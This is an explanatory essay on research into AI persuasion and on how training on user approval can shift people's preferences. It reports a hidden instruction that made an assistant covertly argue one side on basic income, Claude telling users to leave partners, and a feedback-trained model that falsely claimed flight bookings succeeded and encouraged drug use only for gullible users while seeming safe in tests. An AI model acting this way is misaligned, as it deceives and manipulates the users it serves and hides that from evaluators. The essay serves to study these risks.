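In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could do something similar less obviously by secretly instructing its chatbot to favor one side of an issue whenever it comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work.

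Researchers built an AI assistant with web search and voice, like the commercial ones, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could provide a document describing their preferences, so the new one had some information about them from the start. For four weeks, participants were paid to use the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

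The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

- A covert group of 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- A control group of 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
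- The other 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came up. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday worries about money and work.

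Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations toward the assistant's side, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This shift was barely statistically significant on a test that looked only for movement in the predicted direction. The single open conversation moved attitudes 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The covert argument would have shifted it by about 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

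### Why so little got through

The main obstacle was that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Without that change, more than 40 percent would have missed the topic. Most other political subjects would have come up even less often. Questions about immigration made up 0.3 percent of conversations, and questions about abortion 0.04 percent.

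The rarity of these arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Being in the covert group made a person 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

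A passing remark may be a weak form of persuasion. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg's finding that AI persuades by putting a lot of information into a conversation.

The comparison also somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect right after it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's 0.36. These people weren't randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive. The researchers dropped a planned survey of everyone four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's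 effect would have lasted.

In an earlier test on the same platform, run during the first weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly favored social media for some of them and gave others a balanced account. The biased version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.06 after nine weeks. So on the day it happens, a single conversation may be far more powerful than weeks of hints, but two months later the difference may be small.

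Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion also has a commercial cost. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Each difference was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. But the covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Participants were paid to use the assistant regularly, so the experiment can't show whether customers would leave.

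A determined company could do more than this by raising a topic more often, training the model to be persuasive instead of adding a few lines of instructions, or steering it toward biased sources. But it would risk exposure, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers. Opinions on most policies that parties fight over would also probably be harder to shift than opinions on basic income. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of a modest amount of argument on one policy.

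The study didn't test values. The survey item closest to a principle was a statement that everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, whether or not they work. Someone who had come to care more about equality should also have become more supportive of policies such as cheaper medical care for the poor. The weekly surveys included questions about other policies, which might make a rough check possible.

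### Whether laboratory results overstate AI's influence

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. People rarely discuss elections with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the American midterms, elections came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude.

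This dispute isn't about whether to believe the experiments. Joshua Kalla, who worked on the basic income study, also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), in which chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. According to Import AI (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI beat debaters and canvassers, also see how and where people will use AI's persuasive ability as the open question.

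In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. According to Simon, they estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. If that is right, the difficulty of getting attention reduces AI's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

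Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an unauthorized experiment on unpaid users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The Decoder reports that over about four months their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, the forum's symbol for a changed view. The posters did not know they were in an experiment, but unlike most of Velez's participants, they had raised the subject themselves, and they had asked for counterarguments.

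How long the effects last matters as much as how many people they reach. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in an experiment on the 2024 presidential election, about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later. That remainder matters a lot to a campaign that reaches people shortly before they vote, but much less to somebody who wants to change their outlook for good.

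*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues the other side. It describes a future AI that reaches people through everything they read, so that when they encounter a lie, half a dozen sources have already confirmed it, all of which trace back to the same system. This scenario is hypothetical, but Velez's experiment isn't evidence against it, because the participants still heard about the economy from newspapers and friends, unlike recruits to an isolated religious group.

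The laboratory experiments seem to measure correctly the same-day effect of a persuasive conversation. Multiplying that effect by the number of people who use chatbots would overstate the total, because not all of them will have such a conversation. The overstatement is smaller for subjects that users bring up on their own, and many users ask chatbots what to do about a marriage, a friend or a job.

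### Handing value judgments to the AI

Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who described the resident deciding about a forest, looked for such conversations among 1.5 million that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time. To protect users' privacy, an AI model read and classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations. In a check against human ratings on a four-level scale, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's.

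One of their categories is *value judgment distortion potential*, where a user lets the AI make moral judgments or interpret her own values for her. At the lowest level, the AI helps her work out what she thinks. In a mild case, she occasionally asks for its opinion but makes up her own mind. In a moderate case, she regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she systematically leaves such questions to it and may say she trusts only its ethical guidance.

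According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. Severe cases are rare, but there would be nearly 50,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations, a volume the researchers use as an illustration. Two related categories cover conversations that could give users false beliefs and those in which users leave important actions to the AI. Across all three categories, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

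Many of the severe conversations were about romantic partners. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner loved them, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. The AI called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave, without asking what they wanted from a relationship. Users rarely objected. They had nearly always asked for the AI's judgment, unlike users of the covert assistant, which slipped in opinions nobody had requested.

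### The difference between potential and harm

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" with the example of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness. She could easily override what he wants, but she may choose not to. The researchers can see from a transcript that a user let an AI judge her husband, but they usually can't see what she values in a marriage, so they can't tell whether the AI's verdict matched her values.

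To identify actual harm, they looked for signs within the same conversation, such as a user who came back to say she regretted what she had done. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 percent, signs that users had acted against their own values. They found no case in this sample in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't her own.

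The regrets they describe were about texts that the AI had drafted and people had sent to a partner, a relative or someone they were dating. The senders later wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." They had acted out of character, but their values hadn't changed, because they were using those values to condemn what they had sent.

The method would miss a woman whose priorities really had changed over months of such conversations, because she would have nothing to regret and would look like any satisfied user. The researchers point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice, and say that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from one month to the next.

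The category is also broad. People have always asked friends and priests whether they were in the wrong, and someone who accepts the answer may be learning how to apply a value she already has. Even the severe cases are evidence only that some users rely heavily on a chatbot's judgment. Such reliance could change their values, but nobody has checked whether it did.

### What users approve of

Claude's users can rate conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic keeps the rated conversations for longer. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 of them, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion were rated thumbs-up more often than average. Some conversations showed signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a judgment that wasn't hers, and their approval rate was well below average.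 Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The approval doesn't prove that people like giving up their judgment. They may like confident, personal answers, and those are the most likely to make decisions for them. Users also rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

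Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this set over the year. The researchers can't say whether users grew more willing to discuss personal problems or the people who click the button changed. But if developers train chatbots on such clicks, the higher approval is a problem whatever its cause.

### Why training on approval could favor changing users

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people to rate or compare answers and making the kinds of answer people prefer more likely. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or song, learn from clicks in a similar way. If a system can influence the person whose approval it is trained on, it can get more approval either by giving her what she already likes or by changing her tastes to match what it gives her.

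Suppose a viewer, Maria, rates a video app's choices from 0 to 10 each week. She likes long documentaries, but good ones are scarce, so an app that shows only documentaries gets 6 a week, or 60 over ten weeks. If the app instead shows her celebrity gossip, which never runs out, she rates it 4 a week for three weeks. By then she has acquired a taste for it, and she rates it 8 a week for the remaining seven. The total is 12 + 56 = 68, so a program trained to get the highest ten-week total will learn to show her gossip. By her original tastes, she would have rated those last seven weeks only 2 each, for a total of 12 + 14 = 26.

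| What the app shows | Total by her tastes at the time | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 60 | 60 |
| Gossip | 68 | 26 |

The program can change Maria's tastes just by learning which sequence of videos earns more, even if nobody at the company wants her tastes to change and the program has no representation of tastes.

The result depends on how many weeks ahead the program counts. Over *n* weeks, where *n* is at least 3, documentaries earn 6*n* and gossip earns 12 + 8(*n* − 3), so the two are equal at six weeks. A program that counts only the next five weeks would leave her tastes alone, while one that counts seven or more would change them.

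Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the formal theory behind examples like this. The usual mathematical model of a learning system has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions lead from one situation to another, and a single fixed *reward function* that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ comes with its own reward function. Someone then has to decide which θ does the scoring. Two natural choices are:

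real-time reward = sum over all weeks of R(week *t*, scored by θ in week *t*)

initial reward = sum over all weeks of R(week *t*, scored by θ at the start)

For gossip, the first gives 68 and the second gives 26. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks in effect maximize the first, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment.

They also prove a general version of the result about looking ahead. Suppose a person can be in one of two states of mind, and the change from the first to the second is permanent. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward and looks far enough ahead will always cause the change. In Maria's case, 8 a week is more than 6, so the higher reward eventually makes up for the three poor weeks.

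Making the system shortsighted doesn't reliably solve the problem. Misleading headlines get clicks today but erode readers' trust in a site later, so a system optimized only for immediate results will use them. A system optimized over a longer period may learn to avoid them.

### Which version of a person to satisfy

Scoring everything by Maria's original tastes would protect her documentaries, but it can also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a client, Charlie, approves of when he starts. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In an example they adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An assistant that kept serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and then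 to remain one, even though it made him miserable.

Chatbot developers usually collect ratings after people have seen an answer. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring everything by the person's *final* state of mind, which leaves a system even freer to change the person's values. Maria would judge even the first three weeks by her values in week ten, so her early dislike of gossip would no longer count against the system.

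They compare eight such rules, and all have flaws. Some reward influence that the person would object to, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off by her own standards as with no system at all. In several of their examples, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

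The ratings alone can't determine which changes are acceptable. If we replace the gossip with symphonies, the same ratings describe Callard's student, who sat through weeks of music that bored her and ended up loving it. She too would have scored those later weeks poorly by her original tastes. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with identical mathematics can make an influence look welcome. Unlike Maria, the student set out to change and could stop, but the ratings don't include that information.

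### Models trained on simulated users

Some of the same researchers tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first. After a few rounds of training, it told users it had booked flights when the booking had failed, and encouraged those who wanted to take drugs.

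In one version, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users from the hints, gave harmful encouragement only to them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who tested it on typical users would have seen nothing wrong. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the behavior. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

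Mostly, the model found people who already wanted something harmful and agreed with them, so it didn't change their preferences. The conversations closest to Maria's case involved users who were undecided, for example about trying a cigarette. Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later answers more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try. The researchers admit that this setup was unrealistic, and they had designed it to reward harm. So the experiment shows that a model can learn such a strategy when it leads to higher ratings, but not how often the strategy would raise ratings from real people.

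Velez and colleagues took messages that the covert assistant had answered with a remark about basic income, and generated new replies from a model told to argue openly. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer gave the covert replies scores 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval would therefore probably discourage a chatbot from lecturing its users more than from influencing them in ways they enjoy or don't notice.

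Sharma and colleagues tested a similar program, of the kind Anthropic uses in training, on 360 invented conversations designed to draw the AI into taking over the user's judgment. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and choosing the ones the program scored highest barely changed how often the answers took over the user's judgment. This is a better result than raw thumbs-up clicks would suggest, perhaps because developers had trained the program to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. But choosing by these scores also wouldn't correct a model that already tended to take over users' judgment.

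Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably help form what people want, so developers should measure and limit that influence instead of only satisfying people's current preferences. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and values. Maria's new liking for gossip might remain a momentary want, or she might gradually come to care less about understanding the world. Her ratings would rise either way, so to find out which had happened, the company would have to ask her about things the app never shows, several times over a year, and compare her answers with those of similar people who don't use it.
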